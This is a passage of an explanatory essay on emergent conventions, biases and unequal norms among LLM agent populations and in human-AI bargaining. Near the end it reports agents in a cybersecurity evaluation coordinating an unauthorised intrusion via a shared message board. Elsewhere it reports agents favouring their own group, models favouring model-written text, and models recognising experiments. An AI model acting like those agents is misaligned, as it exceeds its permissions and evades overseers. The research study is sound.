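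The prompt described a game with one partner and never mentioned a population, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but no reason to bring the whole group into agreement. Still, populations running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models by now, settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2 populations took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as populations of 24.

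The naming game can show whether language models keep to an arbitrary pattern once others follow it, and what determines which pattern they end up with. It can't show a disadvantaged group forming, because both agents earn the same whichever letter becomes the convention.

### Why the same letter kept winning

When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. Flint Ashery and colleagues then cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. Without any memory, all four models chose each letter about half the time. Llama 3.1, for instance, picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 tries.

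Populations were far less even. M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it won 26 of 40, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The researchers call this tendency a collective bias because it appears in groups but not in agents tested alone.

The bias arises when agents have mixed experience. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 on the eight most likely histories of two meetings. When both past partners had used the same letter, the model used it too at least 98.9% of the time, as an agent making the best reply would. When one partner had used Q and the other M, neither letter was the better reply, but the model chose M 62% of the time on average across the four mixed histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q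 and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. These choices left the model's next partners with more Ms in their histories, so M's lead grew.

Neutral tags are hard to find because a model's preference can show up only in agents with mixed experience. A researcher could confirm that a model has no preference between Blue and Gold before it has interacted with other agents, and still see Blue come out ahead in every run. Ordinary names can have the same problem. With Llama 3, Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs, whereas F beat J in only 24. To rule out such a preference, researchers would have to test the tags in whole populations and swap them between groups.

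### How many committed agents it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting populations in full agreement on one letter and making some agents always use the other, whatever the rest did. The table shows how many agents this committed minority needed to convert everyone else.

| Model | Agents in the population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
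|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. If agents simply used the letter that most of their last five partners had used, a committed group of about 17% would be enough to convert a large population. With a memory of three, as the Llama 3 agents had, 11% would be enough. The results for Claude, and for Llama 3 when defending M, are close to these figures. Converting Llama 2 took a much larger committed group than this rule predicts.

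Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q even without committed agents, so Q was never a stable convention for that model. The populations' preference for M therefore isn't lock-in, which requires another arrangement that could also last.

Each result comes from only ten runs (three for Llama 3), so the exact thresholds are rough. But the runs show that a few agents can sometimes change a whole population's behavior. Whoever controls those agents could use them to establish or remove an unfair convention.

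### Less room for chance in larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the outcome depends on the number of agents. Because running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much, they extracted the probability that a model would choose each word after each of 1,365 possible memories, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

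The experiments used QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them names for social groups. In groups of 24 agents, interaction strengthened, created or reversed preferences. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" even more often after interacting. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African". Agents that leaned towards "straight" over "gay" mostly settled on "gay".

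Which word a population settled on also depended on the model. Choosing between "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had almost the same preference.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and nearly all runs with a thousand. The number of agents needed to make the outcome certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

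For very large populations, chance drops out and an equation describes what happens:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. For most pairs of words, agreement on the favoured word is stable. Agreement on the other word is either unstable, or stable but unreachable from the usual starting state. For "less" and "more" in Llama 3.1, agreement on either word is unstable, and large populations keep using both.

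In Axtell and colleagues' model, chance decides which group comes out ahead, so neither group loses overall across many separate populations. But accidents average out in large populations, as they did in Poza and colleagues' bargaining simulations. If copies of a language model react slightly differently to two tags, large populations running on that model might therefore favour the same group every time.

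The naming game doesn't directly test whether AI populations lock people into disadvantaged roles. When a population settles on the word "Mexican", the choice neither helps nor harms Mexicans. The "misalignment" in the paper's title refers only to a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group does. Flint and colleagues used one model per population, so it is unclear whether different models' biases would cancel out in a mixed population.

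Mixing helped in Okawa (2026), *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, where agents discussed practical decisions. Okawa adapts a model from physics in which *m* is the group's average choice, from −1 (everyone picks one option) to 1 (everyone picks the other):

*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[β(*Jm*(*t*) + *h*)]

*J* measures how strongly agents conform, *h* measures their own preference for one option, and β falls as their choices become more random. With *J* at 1 and *h* at 0.05, a population that starts evenly split ends with about 98% choosing the slightly preferred option if β is 2, but just over 52% if β is 0.5. The shift from a nearly even split to near-consensus happens around β*J* = 1, sharply in large populations and more gradually in small ones.

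In an experiment by Okawa, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents proposed stock portfolios, then revised them after seeing each other's. When the randomness of their replies was low, a modest initial preference for American companies became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. More randomness made this less likely. Randomness made little difference in Wu and colleagues' hiring game, perhaps because a single model there was following its own record and had no other agents to conform to.

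### When researchers build in the prejudice

The agents in these games remember what others chose, but keep no estimate of whom to trust. Caticha and colleagues simulated 100 learning agents that do. At each step, one agent gives a yes-or-no opinion on some question, and another agent hears it. What the listener learns depends on two numbers. One, *h*_w, is positive if the listener agrees with the message, and its size reflects how sure the listener is. The other, *h*_μ, is positive if the listener distrusts the speaker. From these the listener works out how likely it was to hear that message:

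*Z* = Φ(*h*_w)[1 − Φ(*h*_μ)] + Φ(*h*_μ)[1 − Φ(*h*_w)]

The function Φ turns each number into a probability. The first half of the sum covers a true message from a reliable speaker, and the second half covers a false message from an unreliable one. *Z* is low when a trusted speaker disagrees with the listener or a distrusted one agrees. After each message, the listener adjusts its opinion and its trust in the speaker in the direction that raises *Z*, making the larger change to whichever it is less sure of. A trusted speaker who disagrees therefore tends to change the listener's mind or lose the listener's trust.

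Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent a label, A or B, and made a share *f*_b of the agents biased. A biased listener adds an amount *b* to *h*_w when the speaker has the same label and subtracts *b* when the labels differ. If *h*_w is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, a mildly agreeable message counts as 0.8 when it comes from the listener's own group, which raises trust in the speaker, and as −0.2 when it comes from the other group, which lowers trust.

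From random starting points, the populations ended up in four states.

| Bias | What happens |
|---|---|
| Negative and common, so that agents favour the other group | Members of the same group tend to distrust each other, and no consistent camps form |
| Close to zero, or rare | Two hostile camps form, unrelated to the labels |
| Positive and common (for example, *b* = 0.5 and every agent biased) | Each group trusts its own members, distrusts the other group and holds opposing opinions |
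| Positive and strong, with many unbiased agents (for example, *b* = 1 and half the agents biased) | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |

In the last state, the unbiased agents maintain a split in opinion unrelated to the labels. The split showed no sign of fading in simulations with a million interactions per pair. Anyone who checked only whether the two groups disagreed would miss the discrimination.

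The researchers chose the values of *b* and *f*_b, so their model doesn't explain where prejudice comes from. The 100 agents also weren't language models. Caticha and colleagues used a language model only to check the two learning rules, one listener at a time and without group labels. Its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 tests, and its trust somewhat less often. The researchers leave for future work whether populations of language models fall into the same four states. The bias also works identically in both groups, so it produces mutual distrust without putting either group in a worse role.

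### Unequal influence among equally skilled agents

Agents in a population can also come to listen to some members more than others. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. The study tested whether the village would come to resemble the rural society described by the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, in which obligations weaken with social distance. Six agents belonged to one family, six to another and six to none. In one condition, all the agents began with the same skills, and none had formal authority.

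In each round, the agents formed communities, discussed who should produce what, and proposed work plans for themselves and up to three others. Each agent then chose its own work. Community members pooled what they had produced and divided it according to their preferences.

Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final work plans matched what it had proposed for them. Authority remained unequal to the end. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, while richer agents and those that made more complex speeches had no clear advantage. The link between proposals and authority is partly built into the measure, because an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero. The measure also can't separate influence from good guessing. Agents soon settled into fixed kinds of work, so an agent could score well by proposing what the others were going to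 do anyway.

The evidence that family mattered is mixed. In one analysis of the equal-skills condition, agents that felt closer to their community had more authority if they belonged to a family, with a strong and significant interaction of 0.603. In another analysis of the same condition, the interaction was 0.070 and not significant.

The ranking also depended on extra prompts the researchers had added, which made each agent judge the others emotionally and morally and update how close it felt to them. Without these prompts, average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. (The paper also reports a 70% fall for GPT-4o-mini, but lists the same underlying figures as for DeepSeek, which may be a mistake.) Agents still specialised without the prompts, but they had much less influence on each other's work. The study is therefore weak evidence that language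 models form hierarchies by themselves. Authority also had no clear link to wealth, so a low rank did not necessarily make an agent worse off.

### Whether the models are repeating what they have read

Language models were probably trained on text about the naming game and may be reproducing its known result. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether they recognised them. Most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, which is to repeat it. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. An observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether a population had discovered a convention or was reproducing the published result. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the letters would not help, because the model would still recognise the game's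 structure.

They also object that the program itself makes agents narrow their choices to the last letter that worked, which would make agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this rule is a normal part of the game and explains only how a pair agrees. Different pairs agree on different letters at first, and if agents stuck with whatever had worked, the population would never converge. It is also hard to see how Llama 3.1 populations could have drifted from Q to M if the program had removed every letter but Q.

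The reply to the charge that the models were reciting the literature is that they thought they were playing against one partner, which every model tested said each time it was asked directly. The literature also doesn't explain why M would beat Q, why the favourite would differ between models, or why a population that had agreed on a letter would give way to a committed minority, since the textbook advice would be to stay with the letter that works.

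The reply is convincing about which letter wins and how a convention falls, but less so about why agents agree at all. A model trained on text about coordination games has learned that it should match its partner, and this could help a population converge. The source of the behaviour matters less for the risk among AI agents than for a theory of human society, because deployed agents can form conventions even if they learned to do so from training text. Recitation becomes a problem when researchers want to predict what agents will do in unfamiliar situations. Recitation also doesn't easily explain how Chen's agents responded to reversed histories.

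Language models often recognize what a simulation is testing. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that six recent models guessed what a study was testing in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot that covered only 39 papers. It also reports an audit of 576 simulations with language models, taken from 350 papers. The audit checked whether the agents were varied, interacted with each other, kept a memory, received neutral instructions and were unaware of the study's purpose, and whether researchers compared the results with real human data. At least 91.1% of the studies failed on one or more of these points, and only 14 passed on all six. About half of the prompts contained instructions that determined the outcome in advance. When the auditors repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed.

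The audit assesses simulations as evidence about people, and some of the faults it finds matter less when the question is about AI agents. Identical agents represent a village poorly, but they can represent AI deployments because developers do deploy many copies of one model. Claims about AI agents also don't need to match human data. Leading instructions and experiments that the agents can recognise are still a problem, because deployed agents will usually encounter neither.

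Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody has yet built a proper society of AI agents, because existing simulations lack one or more of its basic features, such as large numbers of agents and agents with their own goals that can conflict. In the naming game, every agent gains from agreement. An agent that negotiates for its user may instead gain from someone else's loss, which is when an unequal norm would matter.

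Recognition is likely to distort bargaining experiments most, because researchers have written a great deal about fair division but not about which letter should win a naming game. In informal tests in early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Most models answered that they had based their choices on published research. The audit covered 16 studies of bargaining and division, and at least half of the six models recognised every one that it could assess. Agents that split evenly in such a test may be giving the textbook answer. Kumar and colleagues' coding agents negotiated over machine time, and agents might behave differently in a negotiation like that if nothing about the task looked like an experiment.

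## When the labelled group is human

A tag should have no meaning at the start, but the word "human" already has many associations. Language models learned from text about people, people already have opinions about AI, and the two differ in speed and skill. Researchers can still isolate the effect of the word by attaching it to players who are otherwise alike, and so far the results mostly favour people. In one experiment, players earned more when others believed they were human. In another, agents stopped favouring their own group when the researchers described the other group as human. However, language models often prefer text written by language models, and a strong one can negotiate better prices than trained people. No study has yet shown a lasting human disadvantage that emerged from repeated interaction.

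### People who appear as AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, they had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and nobody knew their own label.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than the others, £0.73 per round compared with £0.88. Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. They earned less even when all three players accepted the deal. Guaranteeing every player a place in the deal would therefore probably leave most of the gap.

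The gap seems to reflect an attitude people brought to the game, because it showed no clear trend over the ten rounds. Players who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering less to the one labelled AI, whatever their own label. Those labelled human offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI, and those labelled AI offered 3.2 and 2.6. These offers left about 6.3 points for proposers labelled human and 6.2 for those labelled AI, so the disadvantaged players had not learned to ask for less, which they would have done under a 70/30 norm.

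A player labelled human earned about £0.12 more per round than the other two players, even when both were labelled AI. When most players were labelled human, the gap between human-labelled and AI-labelled players was £0.22.

Some groups read that the AI players acted independently, and others read that each acted for a person. The gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between the two. A person who sends an agent to bargain with other people might therefore get worse terms than they would in person, even if the agent bargains just as well.

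### Agents facing a group described as human

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested group labels on 64 AI agents with a version of Tajfel's experiment. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which gave points to two other participants. Column 7 treated the two equally, and lower-numbered columns favoured the one listed first. If the two belonged to different groups, the member of the agent's own group was always listed first. In one payoff matrix, for example, column 7 gave each participant 12 points, while column 4 gave 15 to the first and 9 to the second.

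The three kinds of matrix differed in how much the other group lost for each point that the agent's own group gained.

| Other group's loss per point gained | Average column, other group are agents | Average column, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both participants came from the same group, the average column stayed close to 7. Agents favoured their own group over other groups of agents even when this made the other group lose twice as much as their own group gained. The bias vanished under all three matrices when the other group was supposedly human. Favouritism between groups of agents grew during the experiment, while agents that believed they were dealing with people became more even-handed.

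Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a norm of treating people fairly, which takes effect only when an agent believes that its partner is human. When the researchers tampered with that belief, the bias returned. They warn about uncertainty in general, but they did not test doubts that arise without tampering. Such doubts could be common, since an agent that meets a stranger online often has no proof that the stranger is human.

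The experiment also involved no real people, and the agents received no points themselves, so they lost nothing by being fair. Bargaining is a harder test because an agent can gain by being unfair. If it has learned that people settle for 30, it does better by asking them for 70, even if it has no preference for its own group.

### A preference for text written by models

Someone's writing can reveal that they are human even without a label. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models had to choose which item to buy or recommend. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

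To test whether the model-written descriptions were simply better, Laurito and colleagues asked people to choose between the same kinds of pairs without telling them who had written each description. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

| | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
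|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | **89%** | **36%** | **66%** | **29%** |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The difference between models and people is large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. Only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the models may be reacting to writing style rather than to the writer's identity, and that the comparison needs more human judges. They argue that the harm to people would be the same, because the models would still treat prose style as evidence that a product is good.

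The stakes are higher in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and had several language models write their own versions. After controlling for content quality, they found that most of the major models favoured their own résumés over the human-written ones, with a bias of 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

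That result could mean that each model favours its own writing or that models favour each other's. The distinction matters to applicants, who often cannot know which model an employer uses. When Xu and colleagues compared models' résumés with one another, DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own, but GPT-4o, which had the strongest bias against human writing, did not do so consistently.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two explanations in the data of Laurito and colleagues. The same five models had written the descriptions and chosen between them, so Żatuchin could fit the equation

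*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is how often model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human one, and μ is the overall average. *a*ᵢ measures how attractive model *i*'s text is to all the models, *b*ⱼ measures how much model *j* favours model-written text in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder. γ applies only when a model judges its own text, so it measures any extra preference for that text. Across the three types of item, γ was about 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 5. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did.

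Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on the company's business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin's survey of later work finds that controlling for quality usually shrinks models' apparent preference for their own output. In one study, rewriting both answers in the same style cut the preference by a third to a half. In another, much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, because the answers were correct.

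If models all favour the same kind of writing, people can avoid most of the penalty by having almost any good model rewrite their text. The disadvantage is then not locked in, because each person gains by doing this. Laurito and colleagues instead compare it to a tax on people who want a fair hearing, which would fall most heavily on those who cannot afford the best models or do not know how to use them.

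They also describe a more speculative future in which only AI agents and the companies that own them have access to the best models. Agents might then deal mostly with each other, and people could lose the sales and contacts they need to catch up. Competition might prevent this. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, biased employers eventually lose their influence on the market. A purchasing agent that picks worse products because of how their descriptions are written would likewise cost its owner money. Laurito and colleagues answer that in later economic models, where markets work less smoothly, bias can last. Xu and colleagues also mention, as a possibility and not a finding, that repeated rounds of hiring could entrench the styles that dominant models favor.

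### Bargaining between people and models

Most evidence on how people and language models bargain comes from studying them separately. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Players did not know how much the chips were worth to the others, so it was hard to tell how good a deal the other side was getting.

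Groups of people captured 59% of the possible gains from trade in the version with three colours, and groups of language-model agents captured up to 62%. People made offers that looked fair but that others often rejected, while the language models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted.

People played only with people and models only with models, so the experiment does not show who would gain if people played with these accommodating models. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also from 2024.

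In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, GPT-5, did well against business students who were finishing a negotiation course. When the only issue was the price of a property, the students got an average of 39.7% of the surplus, the value a deal creates beyond what both sides would get by walking away. The students always played the seller, which may explain some of the gap. In a job negotiation with several issues and randomly assigned roles, students got 53.8%, but their lead was not statistically significant. They had been taught this kind of bargaining just before that negotiation.

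These results are about negotiating skill. Each session was a single negotiation, so neither side could form expectations about humans or AI agents as a group. To test for a norm, researchers would need to have people and agents bargain many times with changing partners and remember what happened. They could then hide or swap the labels. If agents demanded more from anyone labelled human, and people accepted less from anyone labelled AI, skill alone would not explain the gap.

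Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value two negotiators of the same kind create together. In another job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87% of the possible joint surplus, and pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. If agents could choose their partners, a gap like this might lead them to avoid people, just as the better-off group can exclude the other when its own partnerships are productive enough. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents did worse than the students, at 80%, but extra software for planning and tracking the negotiation raised that to 90%.

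### Markets where agents act for people

People may increasingly bargain through agents, and their results will then depend on whose agent is better. In Anthropic's Project Deal, employees whose agents ran on Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than those whose agents ran on Haiku, and got better prices. Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 to other Opus agents, although the items may have differed.

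Telling an agent to bargain hard did not close the gap. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got higher prices, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. This is some evidence against the idea that a firm opening style matters more than other advantages, at least when the style comes from a user's instructions.

Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People who cannot tell that their agent is weak have little reason to replace it, so the disadvantage could last even without a norm supporting it. It could also grow if people spent their gains on better agents. Project Deal tested neither possibility, because it ran for only one week and nobody's earnings affected which model they got.

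People who trade without an agent may face a different problem, which is that they reply too slowly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. All the models tested tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. No people traded in this market, but someone who had to read and answer each request by hand would presumably reply last. A buying agent could therefore shut people out even if it had no information about which traders were human. People could avoid this by using an agent, or the market could collect proposals for a fixed time before showing them to buyers.

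### Agents with human identities

An agent that acts for someone might reveal that person's gender or race, and other agents might respond to it. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) studied a related case. They told agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 to answer as, say, a woman or a Black person, and let the agents' partners see these identities. The agents then solved science problems together or tried to persuade each other about a disputed claim. The researchers had the models generate the opening answers and arguments in advance, then swapped the identities without changing those openings.

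Agents given identities from advantaged groups tended to be less persuasive. With GPT-4o, agents playing White people changed the position of an agent without an identity in 66.4% of cases, at least 9.9 percentage points less often than agents playing people of any other race. With Gemini, agents playing men did so in 40.8% of cases, at least 3.8 points less often than agents playing people of any other gender. In joint problem-solving, agents playing men or White people were also more likely to adopt their partner's answer.

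These differences persisted over five rounds of discussion. With DeepSeek, Black agents were more successful at persuading White agents than the reverse, by 20 points in the first round and 24 points in the fifth. With Gemini, the gap rose from 10 to 27 points as the number of persuaders increased. The bias could also affect groups' accuracy. Groups running on GPT-4o were 10% more accurate when Black agents started with the correct answer and White agents with the wrong one than when the positions were reversed.

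People from minorities could still be disadvantaged, because agents also agreed more readily with others who shared their identity. With Gemini, agents changed their position in 46.0% of debates about claims when persuader and listener had the same race, compared with 33.7% of debates overall. If few agents in a population shared a particular identity, they would seldom meet one another and would lose most of that benefit, though Li and colleagues did not vary how common each identity was. Their agents also only played characters rather than negotiating for real people, and nobody lost money when an agent gave way.

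### When nobody needs human labour

People can bargain only as long as someone needs what they offer. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could slowly remove that need. Companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse may fall behind. As organisations depend less on people, people lose influence over them. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losses in another, for example if companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape the law. All of this could happen even if no AI system seeks power or dislikes humans.

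In bargaining theory terms, AI improves the employer's disagreement payoff, which is what the employer gets if there is no deal with the worker. Suppose a worker and an employer can produce 100 together and nothing alone. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. If an AI system could do the job and leave the employer with 60, the worker would add only 40 and get half of that, or 20. If the system left the employer with 90, the worker would get 5.

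A better fallback for the employer also makes workers' refusal less effective. Under a 70/30 norm, an employer with no fallback does better by accepting half once more than 29% of workers insist on it. With a fallback of *d*, that threshold rises to 20/(70 − *d*), which is 67% when *d* is 40. When *d* reaches 50, the employer has no reason to accept half, even if every worker refuses to take less. The South African strikes that helped to end apartheid might have achieved much less if employers had been able to run their businesses without the strikers.

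This would be a different problem from lock-in, because equal division is no longer stable once the employer's fallback exceeds 50. Changing what people expect of each other would not be enough to restore equal division.

One objection is that people may remain useful alongside AI and earn at least as much in absolute terms, even if their share falls. Suppose AI raises what the worker and employer can produce together to 300, and the employer could produce 200 without the worker. The worker adds 100 and gets half of that, 50, which is the same as before AI but now only a sixth of the total. The objection holds only as long as people add something that AI cannot supply more cheaply.

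Another objection is that the gains from AI would go to its owners, so the conflict is between owners and everyone else, and governments can deal with it by taxing profits or spreading ownership. Pensioners, for instance, have incomes that do not depend on their present work. A defender of the argument can answer that pensions arose in states that depended on working citizens, and that people who have lost their economic leverage may find such rights harder to win or keep.

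People could also protect themselves by writing their claims into law while they still have that leverage, before AI replaces much of their work. Whether they would do so in time is hard to predict, because each replacement may benefit the people who choose it, and the loss of influence may become obvious only after many replacements. Laboratory experiments can't settle the question because it involves whole societies over many years.

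## What dissolves an unequal norm

Under a 70/30 norm, dark agents demand 70 and light agents accept 30, and each group's behaviour is the best reply to the other's. O'Connor concludes that moral education and anti-bias training may do little on their own, since members of the lower group already get their best available payoff by demanding Low. A significant number of them must behave differently before the higher group's best reply changes. Remedies can coordinate that change, reduce what agents lose by changing, or alter what agents see and remember.

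### Organised resistance

A dark agent with a memory of 20 starts asking light agents for half once it remembers six Medium demands from them, the smallest number that is more than 2/7 of its memory. If the other fourteen demands are Low, asking for 70 earns 49 on average, while asking for 50 always earns 50. Until then, a light agent that asks for half gets nothing, when it could have had 30 by asking for less.

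Suppose there are fifty agents of each colour and all the light agents start asking for half at the same time. Each dark agent changes after six failed deals, so the light agents lose an average of 180 each. They then gain 20 in every meeting with a dark agent, so they recover the loss after nine such meetings.

Light agents can lose much more by resisting when only some of them resist. The table assumes that groups are large, meetings are random, agents make no errors, and all other light agents keep accepting 30.

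| Light agents that always ask for half | Dark agents asking for half at any time | A resister's average payoff from dark agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 58% | 29 |
| 40% | 87% | 44 |

A light agent that keeps accepting 30 always gets 30, so when 20% resist, each resister gets about 20 less per meeting for as long as it resists, and the norm survives. In practice, some of the other light agents would happen to meet several moderate dark agents and start asking for half too. If light agents also have a memory of 20, this can spread and overturn the norm once about 24% of them are committed to resisting, although the change is slow at that level.

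An agent that considers only its own payoff would rather let others resist first. Light agents therefore need to coordinate, or someone has to compensate them. A fund that paid 30 for each failed deal would spend about 180 per light agent if they all took part. If it supported only one in ten, it could keep paying forever without changing the norm.

O'Connor cites Bright and colleagues' suggestion that marginalised people may benefit from places where they can communicate and coordinate. For AI agents, such a place could be dangerous. Caticha and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had separate tasks but used shared infrastructure as a message board, where they exchanged discoveries and took on each other's goals. Dark agents could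 also use a shared channel to bring the old norm back. Starting from equal division, a light agent with a memory of 20 settles for 30 after nine High demands.

Experiments with people confirm that a committed minority can overturn a convention. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face and each gave it a name. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After a group settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

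In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% adopted it. In one pair of groups, one additional confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 9 to 13 partners and chose the best reply to what those partners had done. This rule correctly predicted 80% of their choices. In the researchers' model, people with very short memories are easier to convert, but the threshold stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 interactions. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply to every convention.

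Their figure is close to the 24% calculated above, but an unequal norm would probably be harder to overturn. Each dark agent loses 20 per meeting when equal division replaces the norm, so it has a reason to resist, whereas nobody in the naming game lost anything by adopting the new name once others used it. The confederates also kept to their name because the researchers had told them to, while light agents have to absorb the losses from failed deals. Committed minorities of language-model agents have overturned naming conventions too, but those agents also had no resource to divide.

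### Better outside options

A light agent loses less by resisting if it still gets something when a deal fails. With a disagreement payoff of 20 instead of zero, a failed demand for half leaves it 10 worse off than accepting Low, rather than 30. Asking for half also becomes the better choice once more than a third of dark agents have moderated their demands, rather than more than 60%. If the disagreement payoff is above 30, the light agent has no reason to accept Low, even if every dark agent demands 70 and no other light agent resists.

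The alternative has to come from outside the norm. If a light agent walks away from one dark agent only to meet another that demands 70, its fallback is still just 30. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, where coding agents negotiated over a shared machine, an operator could guarantee each agent some machine time if the talks failed. For people dealing with AI agents, the equivalent might be a right to buy on published standard terms.

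Improving only one side's fallback could eventually reverse an unequal norm instead of making it equal. If light agents can fall back on more than 20 and dark agents on nothing, Nash's solution, the division with the largest product of gains, gives 70 to the light agents.

Giving everyone the same fallback, set between 30 and 50, avoids this. If the fallback is 35, neither side would accept 30, and both would prefer 50 to a failed deal, so equal division is the only settled bargain left. A dark agent with a memory of 20 now holds out until it remembers twelve Medium demands instead of six, because it loses less from each failed deal. But light agents lose nothing in the meantime, since each failed deal gives them 35, more than the 30 they used to accept. Once everyone divides equally, hardly anyone needs the fallback, so it costs little to maintain.

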